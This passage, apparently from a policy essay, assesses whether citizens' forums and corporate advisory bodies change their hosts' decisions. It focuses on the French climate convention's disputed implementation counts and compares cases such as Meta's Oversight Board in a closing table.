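A forum that relies on its host for month-to-month funding may hesitate to criticise it, and new management at the host can close the forum. The Oversight Board's trust fund protected it when it rebuked Meta in 2025, whereas Twitter could disband its advisory council by email. But a forum can have influence without secure funding. The Danish Board of Technology advised parliament for 25 years on state funding that the government eventually withdrew.

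Outside monitoring makes it riskier for a host to exaggerate. Font and colleagues suggest that proposals from Spanish participatory budgets did so well partly because residents often oversee how the council carries them out, and partly because the council has already set the money aside. In Dakota County, Minnesota, officials called a citizens' jury back to vote on whether a new land-use plan reflected its advice. But monitoring can't force a host to act, and Meta has still not published the election measures that the Oversight Board asked for.

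Laws, customers and campaigns can give a host reasons to change that a forum cannot. Intel, for example, made concessions to its neighbours because it needed their consent to a new pollution permit. Elmqvist and colleagues describe a similar situation in 1970s Scandinavia, where workers helped decide how employers introduced automation at a time of strong unions and legal protection.

Yet pressure doesn't always make a forum more useful. The Sybron chemical plant was under pressure after a leak and a fire, but the clearest results of its panel were repairs to local amenities. Sometimes pressure brings about the main change without a forum, as when Shell abandoned its plan to sink the Brent Spar before its dialogue began.

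### The French president's promise

The French Citizens' Convention on Climate is the best test of a public promise made in advance, because no other host promised so much. President Emmanuel Macron set it up after the "yellow vest" protests against a rise in fuel tax. From October 2019 to June 2020, 150 people chosen by lot worked out how France could cut its emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice". They made 149 proposals, and lawyers helped them draft legal texts.

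In April 2019 Macron promised to send the proposals "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or straight into regulations. Terra Nova's *Convention citoyenne pour le climat* (2020) notes that this applied to the most finished proposals. Parliament also remained free to vote down any proposals it received.

In June 2020 Macron rejected three proposals: a tax on dividends, a lower speed limit on motorways and a change to the preamble of the constitution. He promised to implement all the others, according to an official answer published by the Assemblée nationale. IEA's *Citizen's Climate Convention in France* lists a climate and resilience law, adopted in August 2021, as one of the means of doing so.

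#### What the government enacted

Many proposals were weakened. Members had wanted serious damage to the environment, or "ecocide", to be a crime, but the government made it a lesser offence. A ministry source told Natura Sciences that the government openly accepted such differences. Members had also asked for a national cycling fund to rise from €50 million to €200 million a year. Réseau Action Climat (2020), a network of environmental groups, found that the government's recovery plan instead offered up to €200 million in total for 2021 and 2022, through the regions. The consultancy Carbone 4 pointed out that the bill's own impact study found its measures would not achieve the 40% target.

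Some results are harder to classify. According to a comparison on the convention's own website (Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat, 2021), the bill would make environmental labels compulsory only if European law allowed it. This fell short of a firm requirement but went further than existing French law.

#### How many proposals succeeded?

The answer depends heavily on who counted. CDURABLE.info published the campaigners' analysis in *Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat* in December 2020. The advocacy group European Alternatives made another count, and the blog Public Deliberation reported a third count in *What went wrong with the French climate convention*. Two academic teams looked again years later. One was Pfeffer's, and the other published *Policy Impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate* (Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith, 2025).

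| Who counted | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| French government, 2020 | Proposals the president undertook to implement | 146 of 149 (98%) |
| Réseau Action Climat, in CDURABLE.info | Measures that fell far short of the proposals | About 30 of 51 |
| European Alternatives | Proposals "effectively implemented" | 15 (about 10%) |
| Public Deliberation | Accepted unchanged; accepted with changes | 10%; 37% |
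| Averchenkova and colleagues | Implemented; implemented in modified form | 20%; 51% |
| Pfeffer | Proposals that changed a decision | 48 |

Some of the disagreement comes from timing. The government counted what it intended to do, the campaigners counted before parliament had considered the bill, and the academics could include later measures. Much of the rest comes from the word "modified". Someone checking whether the government kept its word may count a weakened proposal as a failure, while someone looking for any effect on policy will count it as a success.

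The people counting also had interests. The campaigners wanted a stronger bill. The European Climate Foundation commissioned the study by Averchenkova and colleagues. One of its authors, Graham Smith, coordinates the network on climate assemblies that published it. Only Pfeffer's team asked what would have happened without the convention. If they divided up the convention's proposals in the same way, their 48 cases would be about a third of the total.

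At their last meeting, the members gave the government 2.5 out of 10 for its chances of reaching the 40% target. Modern Ghana's *Citizens' panel slams French government response* reports an overall mark of 3.7, while Carbone 4 reports 3.3.

#### What the promise achieved

The convention influenced far more decisions than the other five assemblies Pfeffer studied, and the promise probably helped. It gave members a reason to write detailed proposals, and Averchenkova and colleagues found that the government was more responsive to those. It also gave members a specific commitment to hold the president to. Some of the proposals were new to political debate. But the government still chose among the proposals much as the Spanish councils had, and preferred incentives to regulation.

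The promise included no way to decide what counted as keeping it. Forteza (2021) raised the matter that May on a citizen's behalf, in a written parliamentary question to the environment minister titled *Reprise « sans filtre » des propositions de la CCC*. The question lapsed 13 months later, when Forteza's term as an MP ended. In 2023 France's national audit office, the Cour des comptes, opened an inquiry into how the government was carrying out the climate law, but the inquiry could not help proposals that had never made it into the law.

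Giraudet and colleagues (2022), who had observed the convention, recommend firmer commitments about follow-up. One of them had sat on its governing committee. Smith likewise blames short political memories and missing follow-up, in an interview with Missions Publiques, one of the firms that ran the convention (*Citizens’ assemblies embody spaces of possibility and hope*).

### Does good design change hosts, or do willing hosts choose it?

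A host has good reasons to ask about a real decision, send senior people and promise a response if it is open to change, and to avoid all three if it has already made up its mind. Well-designed forums would therefore be followed by more changes even if the design had no effect. Font and colleagues partly accept this, since they treat spending on a good exercise as a sign that the council is committed to acting on the results.

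Comparing France with Britain does little to solve the problem. The Carnegie Endowment (2020) notes that both countries held climate assemblies after protests, and Pfeffer found influence in at most one of the British assembly's recommendations. But Macron chose to make his promise and had just faced a revolt over fuel tax, while the British assembly advised committees of parliament, which do not run the government. Any of these differences could explain the result. Comparing Denmark's panels with Britain's has the same weakness, and so does comparing a company that volunteers for scrutiny with one that avoids it.

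Comparing proposals from the same forum works better. The host's general willingness to accept proposals is the same for all of them, so it can't explain why Spanish councils rejected the expensive and challenging ones more often. But the proposals also share the forum's design, so we can learn about cost and politics from this comparison, not design.

Across the 571 proposals in the Spanish data, the correlation between the quality of an exercise and support for the proposal inside the council was only 0.06, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Councils therefore don't seem to have reserved their best exercises for proposals they already liked. Councils that ran better exercises may still have been more open-minded in general, which the study did not measure.

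In two cases, someone other than the host imposed the design feature. American regulators required Intel to get residents' consent for its permit, and the residents won concessions. Scottish law required ministers to answer their assembly, but nothing changed. Two cases can't settle much, but they suggest that participants have more influence when they can withhold something the host needs than when they are only entitled to a reply.

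The best evidence that binding rules matter comes from Meta, after it became less willing to be guided by its Oversight Board. By January 2025 it was relaxing its rules on hateful speech with no sign that it had consulted the Board. Yet when the Board ordered it to remove posts that April, it was bound to comply and did. It stalled on the non-binding recommendations that came with those rulings, although they came from the same body and dealt with the same subject. A binding rule works only while the host keeps it, and Facebook had earlier abolished its user votes.

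An experiment could answer the question more directly. A foundation that pays for 40 local panels could randomly choose 20 hosts, require them to reply to every recommendation by a set date, and then compare what they did with what the other 20 did. None of the studies described here did this.

The objection matters less to someone deciding whether to take part. Even if a promise to respond only shows that the host is willing to listen, it helps them judge how much taking part is likely to achieve. So does a company's refusal to name the decision it is making or to say when it will reply.

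### The cases compared

The last column grades the evidence that the forum caused the change, on the scale used for the earlier cases.

| Forum | Features it had | Features it lacked | Outcome | Evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French climate convention | Public promise; wide remit; outside pressure | Binding force; agreed follow-up | Changed decisions on 48 proposals | Traced and independently confirmed |
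| Oversight Board, rulings on posts | Binding force; protected money | Power over general rules | Meta reversed its decisions | Traced |
| Oversight Board, "shaheed" | Pending decision; duty to respond; monitoring | Binding force | Meta changed its instructions to moderators | Traced |
| Vulcan's plant panel | Company took part; independent expert; outside pressure | Binding force | Company phased out its waste wells | Traced |
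| UK research council, nanomedicine | Pending decision; early timing; staff attended | Option to reject the programme | Council left out automatic implants | Traced |
| OpenAI's survey | Company published its method and response | Discussion; option to reject a product | Company clarified one rule | Traced |
| Danish panel, 1987 | Pending decision; close ties to parliament | Duty to respond | Parliament excluded animals from a research programme | Matched |
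| Shell's Brent Spar dialogue | Pending decision; company took part | Influence over the abandoned sinking | Shell reused the hull in a quay | Matched |
| Meta's virtual-reality forum | Promise of a public response | Named decision; outside monitoring | Meta added a tool to detect abusive speech | Matched at best |
| Unilever's Contact Group | Company took part; early start | Duty to respond | Company dropped modified ingredients after customers objected | None found for this decision |
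| *GM Nation?* | Pending decision; option to say no | Clear promise about the result | Ministers approved a modified maize | None found for the approval |
| NanoJury UK | Early timing; promised response | Pending decision | No formal response after nearly two years | None found |
| Facebook's 2012 votes | Pending decision; option to say no | A reachable threshold | Facebook adopted terms that voters had rejected | None found |
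| Scottish climate assembly | Legal duty to respond | Binding force | No decision changed | None, after an independent check |
| Colombia's AI consultation | Pending decision | Enough time; itemised response | Final text kept the draft's structure and content | Host says so |
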